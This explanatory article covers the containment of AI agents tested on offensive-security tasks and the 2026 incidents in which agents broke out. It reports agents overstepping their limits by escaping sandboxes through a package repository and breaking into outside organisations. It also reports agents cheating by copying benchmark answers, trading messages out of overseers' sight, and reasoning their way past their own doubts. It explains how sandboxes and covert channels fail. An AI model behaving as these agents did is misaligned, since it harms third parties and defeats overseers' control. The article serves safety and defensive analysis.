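# Containing AI agents whose task is to find and exploit security flaws

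## What these agents are asked to do and what surrounds them

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. Companies have long hired people for this work. AI developers and government institutes now also give it to AI agents, mostly in tests that measure how much harm a new model could do if misused. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps to complete a task. The tests run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the programs inside it from affecting anything outside. In 2026, several agents under test nevertheless broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

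### A small exercise

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant proves a hack succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. Suppose a tester builds three machines in a sandbox for an invented chain of bakeries. The agent works from the first. The second takes the bakery's orders and stores the flag, a random string of characters, in a file that customers cannot open. The third runs the payroll. The tester instructs the agent to retrieve the flag from the order server and leave the payroll machine alone. The agent examines the order server, guesses where a programmer may have been careless, tries the guess, reads the error message and tries something else, perhaps for hours. When it submits a string, a program called the scorer determines whether the agent has passed.

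Nobody tells the agent how to get in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's real exercises similarly, with a fictional scenario, a secret on another machine, and no prescribed method. A test that spelled out the route would measure how well a model follows directions rather than how well it finds a way in.

### Why the safeguards come off

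Developers run these tests before release to learn what protection a model will need once the public can use it. OpenAI gives this reason in its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. By July 2026, when it searched for test runs that might have had internet access, it had 141,006 to check.

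A released model usually comes with classifiers, separate programs that screen its work and block dangerous uses. If they stay on during a test, the test measures the classifiers. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, with the company's default filters on, did not reach its first action in 88.2% of attempts and got no further than looking around in the rest. With the filters off, it produced 120 working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also switches the classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute wants to know what a model can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

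Turning "safeguards off" by removing a classifier leaves in place whatever caution the model acquired in training. GPT-5.4 still refused 36 of the tasks that Wang and colleagues gave it, and the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had also kept their safety training. OpenAI went somewhat further. Its statement, reproduced in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), describes models with "reduced cyber refusals". In all these cases the developer removed a layer that would probably have stopped an attack on a third party, and so relied more on the remaining layers. Anthropic concedes that such testing is safe only if the containment works.

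### The layers around the agent

The innermost layer is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the host's operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory and hardware. A virtual machine runs its own kernel and is usually harder to escape. Wang and colleagues put each agent in a container with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and ran the target software elsewhere. When the target was the Linux kernel, they ran it in a virtual machine, a sensible precaution because a container would have shared the host's kernel.

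Network rules govern outbound access, which means any network path, direct or through another service, from the sandbox to systems outside it. These rules vary a good deal. Wang and colleagues sent all traffic through a checkpoint that allowed only a short list of addresses for standard software and build tools, partly for security and partly so that agents could not look up answers on the web. At OpenAI the rules depended on the job. Some runs had no outbound access, and others allowed limited browsing through a controlled cache. In the evaluation that went wrong, AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools.

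The words "or through another service" matter because of the package repository. Agents doing software work constantly need to install packages, and the repository supplies them so that the sandbox need not contact the internet itself. OpenAI used a commercial product called Artifactory for this. The repository connects to both the sandbox and the outside world, so the sandbox is only as closed as the repository is. The design assumes that the repository will only supply packages. That assumption failed in July 2026, when the agents got out through the repository even though, as OpenAI (2026) stresses, the test gave them no direct internet access.

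People make up the outermost layer. Monitoring software raises an alert, staff on call decide whether to stop the run, and somebody may later read the transcript, the record of what the agent did and wrote. Some experiments involve too many agents for staff to read along as they work. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

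### ExploitGym

Those experiments used ExploitGym, a benchmark that academic researchers published in May 2026 with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It tests whether agents can carry out one step in an attack, turning a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Many vulnerabilities do nothing worse than crash a program, but to succeed here an agent must make the target run code that its security rules should forbid.

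The benchmark has 898 tasks, each built on a real flaw that the software's maintainers have since fixed. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code), and 193 involve the Linux kernel. For each task, the agent receives the program, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and a live copy of the target to attack. The researchers can switch the target's standard defences on or off. With the defences off and a limit of two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers repeated the solved tasks with the defences on, the counts fell to 45 and 21.

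Scoring has two stages. The agent must first submit the flag, which the system generates afresh and which legitimate use of the target does not reveal. A second AI agent then reads the transcript and judges whether the attack really used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attacks; one agreed with the experts on all of them and the other on 56. The second stage guards against reward hacking, which means passing in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI seems to have run the benchmark without the second stage in July. METR understands that the flag alone would have been enough to pass, although the agents believed it would not be.

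Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, meaning they cannot be solved in the intended way. Impossible tasks in a test usually come from unnoticed design mistakes, but in ExploitGym they are almost unavoidable, because even specialists find it hard to tell flaws that can only crash a program from flaws that let an attacker control it. The researchers did not have a complete solution for every task, and they list impossible tasks among the benchmark's limitations. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post on the blog abstatisticalconsulting, they later estimated that 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. That would leave roughly 270 to 360 tasks that no agent can pass as intended, and more with the defences on.

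### What an agent can reach and what it may touch

An agent's technical boundary is the limit of what it can reach. Its authorised boundary is the limit of its scope, which is the set of systems and actions the people in charge have authorised, regardless of what the agent can reach. For human testers, the scope is defined in the rules of engagement, a written agreement that covers what they may attack, how and when they may do it, and whom to call.

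Suppose the bakery's payroll machine has no password, and the agent opens it to look for hints about the order server. The agent has left its scope without breaking through any barrier. Now suppose the tester puts a firewall in front of the order server and asks the agent to get past it. The agent does so, reads the flag and stops. It has reached a machine that was closed to it an hour earlier, but every step was permitted.

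There are real cases of both. At AISI, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people, over an internet connection the institute had deliberately provided. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did nearly the opposite. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that it got from a closed test onto the internet and copied the benchmark's published answers. It didn't break into anyone's systems, but it did cheat, so the case is less clear-cut than the bakery's firewall.

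Wang and colleagues write that the flag lies outside the agent's "authorized scope", by which they mean the permissions the target computer grants. The agent must get past those permissions to pass. The same phrase can also mean limits that the agent must never exceed, so it can mislead.

### Why the task itself creates the difficulty

An agent that tidies spreadsheets treats an access control as a reason to stop and ask, but an offensive agent's task is to get past it. A login page on the target looks like any other login page, and the sandbox's own software has the same kinds of flaws as the software the agent is told to attack. Anthropic points out that test designers fill their fictional networks with realistic detail, so a model can't conclude from a convincing target alone that it has left the exercise.

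The skill under test also includes finding routes that nobody foresaw. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the assigned flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, with 157 through the assigned flaw. In the other cases, the agent had usually come across a better flaw nearby. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ones. The researchers treat this as an important sign of capability, and they are right to, because good human testers work the same way. But an agent that uses the same approach to break into the package repository instead of the target is escaping its containment.

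Agents often gain nothing by being cautious. AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms in a defended network. Impossible tasks add to the incentive to misbehave, because an agent can pass them only by unintended means. It is uncertain how much misbehaviour this explains. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and some of its own prompts wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

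### The public incidents

OpenAI described an early, mild case in September 2024, in the system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for its o1 models. Nearly all the other cases became public within a few months in 2026. Willison (2026) has kept a running record of them in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment in a letter.

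One testing company, Irregular, ran the exercises behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google Gemini incidents and one of OpenAI's. The developers blame the open internet connection on a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says instead that the access was there for realism and that the companies had never fully agreed on procedures. Some entries below concern agents that were given research or other tasks and were not told to attack anything.

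| Made public | Agent | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | Target failed to start; model got the flag through a misconfigured service on the test's host | OpenAI's system card |
| 21 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model | Left the sandbox through the package repository and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 30 July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Entered three organisations' systems over a connection left open in error | Anthropic |
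| 4 August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet during AISI tests | AISI |
| 4 August 2026 | OpenAI models | Broke into a real website that shared a fictional target's name | Axios |
| 5 August 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Broke into an outside organisation after a tester left internet access open | Office of Senator Blunt Rochester |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached the internet and copied a benchmark's answers | The Next Web |
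| After 31 August 2026 | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | OpenAI agents | Attacked RubyGems, a public package service, in May | Willison |
| 18 September 2026 | Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems in May, then stopped | Willison |
| September to October 2026 | OpenAI agents on research tasks | Traded messages on public wikis; Wikimedia found related activity on its sites | Willison |
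| October 2026 | Anthropic agents | Reportedly submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US government website | Willison |

People who have studied these cases disagree about the remedy. Some say the sandbox must contain the agent whatever it intends. Others say the agent's instructions must be truthful about what is in scope. A third group says developers must train the model to stop at limits even when nothing blocks it.

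## First view: the sandbox must hold whatever the agent intends

On this view, an agent that escapes its sandbox has exposed a fault in the sandbox, and engineers should investigate that fault. The agent's intentions hardly matter. People who build secure systems thought this way long before AI agents existed, and their reasoning goes back to a 1973 note.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program someone else wrote. If the program did its job badly, the customer would at least have the wrong answers as evidence. But it might also pass the data to its author, and the customer would probably never know. The confinement problem is how to run such a program so that it can't transmit information to any program except the one that called it. Lampson wanted a solution that would work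 for every possible program. Some programs might stop working under confinement, but none could leak data, whatever its author had intended.

Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the author can open later. Others use what Lampson called covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. If the author gets a copy of the bill for the program's work, the program can encode a little of the data in the amount. If the author has another program running on the same machine, the confined program can alternate between heavy and light work, and the other program can detect the pattern in the machine's speed. A covert channel may be very slow, but it works as long as the confined program has any effect on the machine.

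All of these routes depend on sharing. If one program can change something and another can notice the change, the first can send the second a yes or no, and by repeating this it can send any message. A lecturer at Portland State University (2007) concluded that the more efficiently computers share their resources, the greater the risk of covert channels. Two copies of the bakery exercise on one host might share a processor, a disk and a package repository, each of which is a possible channel. In 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in their repository.

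Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program never calls any other program. He dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even reading from a disk means calling the operating system. His workable rule was that any program a confined program calls must be confined or trusted. "Trusted" means that the customer believes the program won't leak the data or help another program leak it.

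OpenAI's package repository had to reach the outside world, so it was not confined. Lampson's rule therefore required it to be trustworthy. But it contained flaws that its maker didn't know about, so the sandbox didn't meet the rule even before any agent tried to leave it.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel through which a program could leak data in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking covert channels might mean deliberately slowing the program down, and he suggested that some customers would do better to limit the leakage than to stop it. But to break into a company, an agent has to send requests and read the replies, which it could hardly do by leaking a few bits at a time through changes in the processor's speed. The channels that Lampson found hardest to close are therefore less of a worry here than ordinary services with a network connection.

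### Testing an AI whose motives nobody knows

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, applied this thinking to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. They imagined an AI that learns to play *Super Mario Brothers* for the highest possible score. Human players have already used bugs in such games to skip levels and run their own code. To the AI, a bug would be as much a part of the world as running and jumping. If it used one to get out of the game, it would have the same reason to use another to get out of the program that simulates the console. It would only be trying to raise its score, with no hostility towards anyone.

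Proponents of this view argue that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for, and will probably also want to control the test environment. Testing whether an AI is safe to test may therefore be dangerous itself.

Their requirements for a sandbox go well beyond keeping the AI off the internet. The AI must not be able to alter the logs, disable the automatic shutdown or leave anything behind on the hardware, and tests running side by side must not be able to communicate. An air gap, a physical disconnection from outside networks, meets only some of these requirements. It doesn't protect the logs or the hardware, and developers may create connections across it to work around a technical problem.

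The following year, the same researchers searched a public database of software flaws. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) reports that every major sandboxing product they checked had had a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. The researchers concluded that a sandbox should combine several dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one doesn't compromise the whole sandbox.

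They also graded containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. Medium containment adds measures that are a modest burden, such as live outside supervision and specialised hardware. Heavy containment might allow the AI to answer only a few yes-or-no questions. They expected competing laboratories to refuse heavy containment, and they worried that a researcher with an awkward sandbox would eventually break something important to get the work done. On this scale, the sandboxes around the agents of 2026 were mostly light.

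### What security practitioners said in 2026

Three days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers were calling it the first real-world case of losing control of an AI. Many security specialists saw it as a more familiar kind of problem.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the incident an operational failure and the architecture "just bad design". OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but given them all access to the same component with a network connection. Horatau points out that engineers have had trouble with sandboxes for more than 30 years. Designers of modern web browsers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually get through the sandbox, and add further defences to limit the damage.

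Others agreed about the cause. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the trade publication IT Brew that OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". Another interviewee, Pilling, said that such a model should be tested completely cut off from the internet. The cybersecurity academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. A commentator for WeLiveSecurity, a site owned by the security company ESET, wrote that humans had failed to control the agents.

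According to Horatau, a sandbox should survive an unknown flaw in one of its parts. The practitioners therefore don't think the agents' use of previously unknown vulnerabilities excuses much, though OpenAI could fairly raise it, and it's easy to call a design careless after it has failed. The agents' skill wasn't a complete surprise either. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, for the research group Epoch AI, that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

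The attack on Hugging Face was less unusual than the escape from the sandbox. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers who studied the timeline found old techniques that any capable team of human testers would use.

### Why the layers must be independent

OpenAI drew much the same lesson, writing in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several overlapping controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and limiting the damage. These controls must be independent, so that an agent has to defeat all of them.

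Some invented numbers show why independence matters. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and an agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting through each. If the layers fail independently, one run in a million gets through all three, so a laboratory that launches 20,000 runs has about a 2% chance of seeing an escape. Now suppose that all three layers make an exception for the same package repository, and that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking out through it. The laboratory should expect about 20 escapes, however good the layers are otherwise. If the agents can share what they learn, the number will be higher, because one success helps later runs.

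OpenAI's July escape resembled the case with the shared repository. After one agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, network rules blocked it from connecting to the internet, so it used the repository to get past them. OpenAI had fixed a different flaw in the repository days before. That fix strengthened one control, but everything still depended on the same service.

OpenAI adds that a secure system doesn't stay secure, because somebody makes a mistake or several individually harmless changes combine to open a gap. It therefore recommends continuously using AI agents to attack one's own defences.

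### The argument step by step

On this view, safety should rest on barriers such as the sandbox, because engineers can test a barrier but nobody can verify what an agent intends.

The premise about intentions draws on the worry that an agent may try to pass its tests whether or not it deserves to. An accurate assessment can also go out of date. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI for relying on a judgement of the model's intent from the start of the test. Ramesh (2026) reports in *When the sandbox won't hold* that Alabi thinks a long task can create new risks as the agent acquires new capabilities. Alabi wants a reassessment at every such change, a less drastic remedy than ignoring intent altogether.

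*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, so it may still be possible to judge a particular one. It limits any sandbox that must predict harm before letting something through, but not one that refuses every outside connection, since that requires no prediction.

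A firewall works the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and when it fails a test, engineers have a specific flaw to fix. AISI has published SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark for such tests, and found that frontier models could reliably exploit common mistakes in setting up sandboxes.

The premise about barriers is still weaker than it sounds, because a sandbox that passes its tests has only held against the attackers who tried it. Babcock and colleagues quote the security maxim that anyone can invent a system "that he himself cannot break". When a laboratory has a new model that is better at hacking than anything before it, the most informative test is to have that model attack the sandbox. The laboratory must then run this test in a sandbox that has never been tested against such a strong attacker.

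So the argument gives good reason to rely more on barriers than on a model's apparent intentions, at least while the model is new, but it doesn't show that barriers are enough. Babcock and colleagues regarded containment as a way to test AI safely while researchers develop systems that don't need it, and said plainly that it was not a long-term solution.

### Can a useful sandbox be closed?

The main objection is that a sandbox with no openings would be useless. Agents need software and data, a test of hacking skill needs a realistic target, and somebody has to see the results. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

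Defenders of this view accept that the sandbox will have openings, but deny that an agent needs a live connection to the outside. Keirstead, a critic, told the technology news site The Stack that the agent should send its requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would then put the packages in a read-only location. Keirstead said that standard practice for high-security tests is to add a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. The requests would still carry some information out, as the bill does in Lampson's example, but they can be short and plain, and a person can read them before they are carried out.

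Under this arrangement, the agent has to wait, and it can use only what somebody agrees to supply. These limits may not be worthwhile for an agent tidying spreadsheets, but they are easier to justify for a model that is trying to write working attacks with its usual safeguards off.

Events in September 2026 made the objection harder to dismiss. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents got out again and that OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face attack were not sufficient. By the end of the month, the cryptographer Matthew Green was trying to judge the dispute (Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*). A defender of the first view can answer that OpenAI should have closed the openings in its sandbox instead of repairing them. The company announced only in October that frontier models would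 no longer have internet access during training (Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes an "offline world" for the models, with several layers of defence around it. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the boundaries, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. These results are worrying because they suggest that taking the models offline is not enough to contain them. But testing a barrier should reveal such flaws, and this time OpenAI found them through a planned attack rather than a victim's report of a break-in.

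OpenAI has since described sandboxing as one layer among several. In its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the sandbox is the main protection during research, and the company adds alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff start using a model.

Even a perfect sandbox can't protect what its designers deliberately leave within reach. AISI's agents acted against real people over a connection that the institute had opened for them. In the bakery exercise, the payroll machine is on the same network as the order server. An engineer who relied only on barriers would disconnect the payroll machine, so the tester would never learn whether the agent would have left it alone.

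## Second view: the agent must be told truthfully what is in scope

In the bakery exercise, the payroll machine is off limits only because the tester said so. An agent whose job is to get past barriers can't tell from the barriers which machines it may attack. Supporters of the second view conclude that the agent's instructions must specify those machines, and they trace some of the failures of 2026 to incomplete or false instructions.

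Suppose the tester writes that the sandbox has no internet connection when it does. The order server fails to start, and a real bakery happens to have the same name as the invented one. The agent searches for the bakery, finds the real company's website and breaks into it. It hasn't disobeyed anybody, so a more obedient agent would have done the same.

By relying on the false sentence, the tester also gave up a layer of protection. Because the tester believed the sandbox was closed, they neither checked the connection nor told the agent to stay off it. An instruction to attack the order server and nothing else would have applied whether or not the connection was open.

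### What human testers agree before they start

Companies that hire penetration testers to attack their systems dealt with this problem long ago. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a written plan or rules of engagement before any testing begins. Rules of engagement also authorise acts that the client's policies usually forbid, such as breaking into its systems. The leader of the test team and the client's senior management should both sign them to confirm that they understand the scope.

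The document lists which systems the testers may and may not attack. NIST's example of an excluded system is a payroll database, which a client might consider too important to risk. The client should also state any forbidden activities, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". The testers need to know their working hours, whom to call, when to halt and how to get permission to resume. They also log their actions so that the client can distinguish them from those of a real intruder.

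Testers eventually find a system that isn't on the list of systems in scope. NIST expects them to follow the plan unless they have specific permission to depart from it, normally in writing and from whoever signed off on the work or is in charge of it. If they aren't sure what the plan covers, they should discuss it with the client's contact. Before they start, they should also check that the public internet addresses on their list belong to the client.

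NIST addresses unknown systems most directly in its advice on wireless testing. An unknown device within range may belong to a visitor or to the company next door, so testers should generally identify and locate it rather than probe it. They should generally probe Bluetooth devices only when they are certain that the client owns them. Anthropic's agents faced the same doubt about ownership but mostly treated what they could reach as part of the exercise.

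Human security testing is realistic even though the testers, unlike a real attacker, get a list of targets. When NIST's testers play an outsider who knows nothing about the target, they still receive the addresses they may attack. In a covert test, the client withholds information from its own security staff, not the testers. In Anthropic's exercises, by contrast, the attacker had the wrong information.

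The training organisation SANS offers a worksheet for agreeing such rules. Its stated goal is to keep testers "out of orange jump suits", a joking reference to the real risk of prison.

### The Iowa courthouse

Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company that Iowa's state court administration hired in 2019 to test its computers and buildings. The $75,000 contract included a physical test and named the Dallas County Courthouse as one of the sites (Associated Press, 2019). According to Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* (2019), the testers were allowed to pick locks and follow employees through doors. Coalfire had asked whether to inform the local police in advance, and the courts' head of information technology had marked "no".

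The most detailed account of what followed is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), filed in their later lawsuit. It gives only their side, although much of it relies on police video. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, the two men got into the courthouse, deliberately set off the alarm and waited. They came downstairs with their hands raised and gave a deputy their letter of authorisation. A sergeant telephoned one of the court officials who had signed it, and the official confirmed the job. At 12:54 a deputy told the two men they were free to leave.

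Two minutes later the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and told them that "this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property". His deputies arrested them within eight minutes of his arrival. They spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglary tools. The prosecutor later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020, as Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) announced. The testers sued, and their lawyer, Diaz (2026), in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, put the settlement at $600,000 and described the affair as a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts.

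The procedure usually works. Coalfire's chief executive wrote at the time that the company had done hundreds of similar jobs, and that this was the first in which a letter and calls from the client had failed to get its staff released. On the same assignment, a state trooper had come across the two men in another building, checked their authorisation and let them continue, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

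The Dallas County paperwork defined the scope less clearly than it seemed to. The state first said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not to force its way into a building. After the contract became public, the state and Coalfire issued nearly identical statements admitting to "different interpretations" of its scope. In the released documents, SecureWorld found rules of engagement that allowed physical testing "during the day and evening" and "limited physical bypass". It is unclear whether "evening" includes half past midnight, though DeMercurio and Wynn say it ran from six in the evening to six in the morning. Their court filing limits physical attacks to three locations, but their joint statement gives five.

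The sheriff's objection was more basic. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else, not even the courts, could authorise such a test. A state senator complained that the courts had authorised a break-in at a building they neither owned nor guarded. The Associated Press (2019) reported that outside lawyers investigating for the courts found the contract ambiguous. The lawyers thought the courts could probably manage security in their own rooms, but weren't sure about the rest of the building. They considered the greatest problem to be that neither the court administrators nor Coalfire had considered the effect on the counties.

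NIST's rule for the equivalent problem on computer networks is that anyone else who owns part of the network must usually consent in writing as well. In Iowa, nobody had obtained the county's consent. The state's chief justice later banned testers from physical break-ins and after-hours entry, and ordered court administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review every contract. The two testers think the restrictions that followed went too far and leave weaknesses undiscovered.

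An honest scope statement can therefore still be wrong. The court officials apparently believed that they could authorise the test, and the testers believed them. Similarly, an AI developer that gives an agent a list of targets can authorise attacks only on computers it controls. If a name on the list also belongs to a stranger's website, as happened in one of Anthropic's exercises, putting the name in a prompt doesn't authorise an attack on that website. Somebody has to check first who controls the listed targets, as NIST recommends.

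### Permission without a contract

Many people who look for security flaws have no contract with anyone. In a bug bounty programme, a company publicly offers to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems. The terms usually list the systems people may test and the methods they may not use, such as overwhelming a service with traffic. Many programmes include a safe-harbour clause, in which the company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the terms.

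The promise binds only the company that makes it. A researcher who starts on a listed website and ends up on a supplier's server has no protection there unless the supplier has made the same promise. The company also cannot stop the government from prosecuting.

The US Department of Justice addressed that last problem in May 2022. For the first time, it directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Such research means accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. Searching for flaws to extort a device's owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research. According to the text printed in Legal News (2022), prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before bringing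 any charges under the Act. If the specialists advise against charges, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead.

Lawyers differed slightly on how useful this was. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) welcomed the added clarity for penetration testers and noted that a defendant must have both intended and carried out good-faith research. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* was less enthusiastic because the policy does not affect civil claims. A computer's owner can still sue, so researchers have no firm assurance against liability.

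The policy fits the agents of 2026 badly. An agent that enters a stranger's server does so to find a flag, not to test that server's security or help fix it. Its developer may have meant well, but the policy also requires researchers to take care to avoid harm. To claim the same good faith, a developer would have to show that it designed the exercise to keep strangers safe, and a prompt that doesn't limit where the agent may look would be poor evidence of that.

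### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made the best-known case for the second view on 30 July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the test. An alignment failure would be a fault in the model's own aims or judgement. The company added that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp.

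Anthropic's argument starts from the prompt, which told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model's task is to attack another system, so a model that believed the prompt would take any system it found to be part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this belief arguably reasonable, and it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Whether an action is acceptable can depend on the situation, and here people had misinformed the model about it. Anthropic thought Claude would likely never have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope.

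This last claim was the company's judgement rather than an experimental result. It is plausible for the runs in which the model seems to have thought the real systems were simulated, but less convincing for those in which a model recognised a real company's systems and carried on. Anthropic also conceded in July that one model had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

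A month later, Anthropic revised its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still describes a failure of operational security, but adds two alignment failures. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted evidence that the internet was real in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thinks the set-up contributed. The leading example for the second view is therefore still a reason to write better prompts, but it no longer supports that view as the whole explanation.

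Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to write the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

The change is small but sensible. As with the bakery's false briefing, a connection left open makes the claim untrue, but the instruction still applies, so an agent that finds the connection must not use it.

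Anthropic also wants the monitoring software to receive the written scope, so that it can alert a person and end any run that goes outside it. Without the scope, the software would have no good way to tell which of an offensive agent's break-ins were allowed. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each exercise is solvable. The briefing should be truthful about the task as well as the network. If an agent is told to attack a server that isn't running, its briefing is false even if everything it says about the internet is correct.

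AISI's incident is harder to fit into this argument. The internet access was intentional, so nobody had falsely told the agents that they were offline. But the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI's admission that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

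That assumption was arguably reasonable, since a human tester whose client allowed internet access for downloading tools would hardly conclude that deceiving strangers online was fine. Still, a careful client would have written the prohibitions down, as NIST advises. Supporters of the second view can fairly demand true statements and clear limits. But they can't expect whoever writes the prompt to foresee every bad idea an agent might have, and an instruction restrains only an agent that follows it.

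### What a human tester has that an agent lacks

Human testers fill the gaps in their instructions with what they know about the law and the damage they could do. Agents have much of this knowledge too. Early in one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the attack it was planning would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

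Agents are much less able than human testers to tell where they are. DeMercurio and Wynn could see that they were standing in a real courthouse. An agent has to rely on its prompt and on what its tools return, and the people who build exercises try to make invented companies look real. NIST's testers can look up who owns an internet address. An agent in a properly closed sandbox can't, and an agent in a leaky one could do so only by using the forbidden connection. This is a strong argument for truthful prompts, because an agent with a false briefing may have only a few ambiguous clues that something is wrong, while a human would have many chances to notice.

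A human tester can also telephone someone. In Iowa, the sergeant satisfied himself as to the testers' authority about 12 minutes after they handed over their letter, in the middle of the night. An agent has no such contact unless its designers provide one. They could give it a tool that pauses the run and sends a question to a person, but a laboratory with thousands of runs might not have enough people to answer. Requiring the agent to stop and report would take less staff time. Anthropic already wants this in one kind of test, where a model tries to escape from its sandbox under close supervision and must stop if it succeeds. The same rule would suit an agent that meets an unlisted system. Some runs would go unfinished, but that seems a minor loss compared with a break-in.

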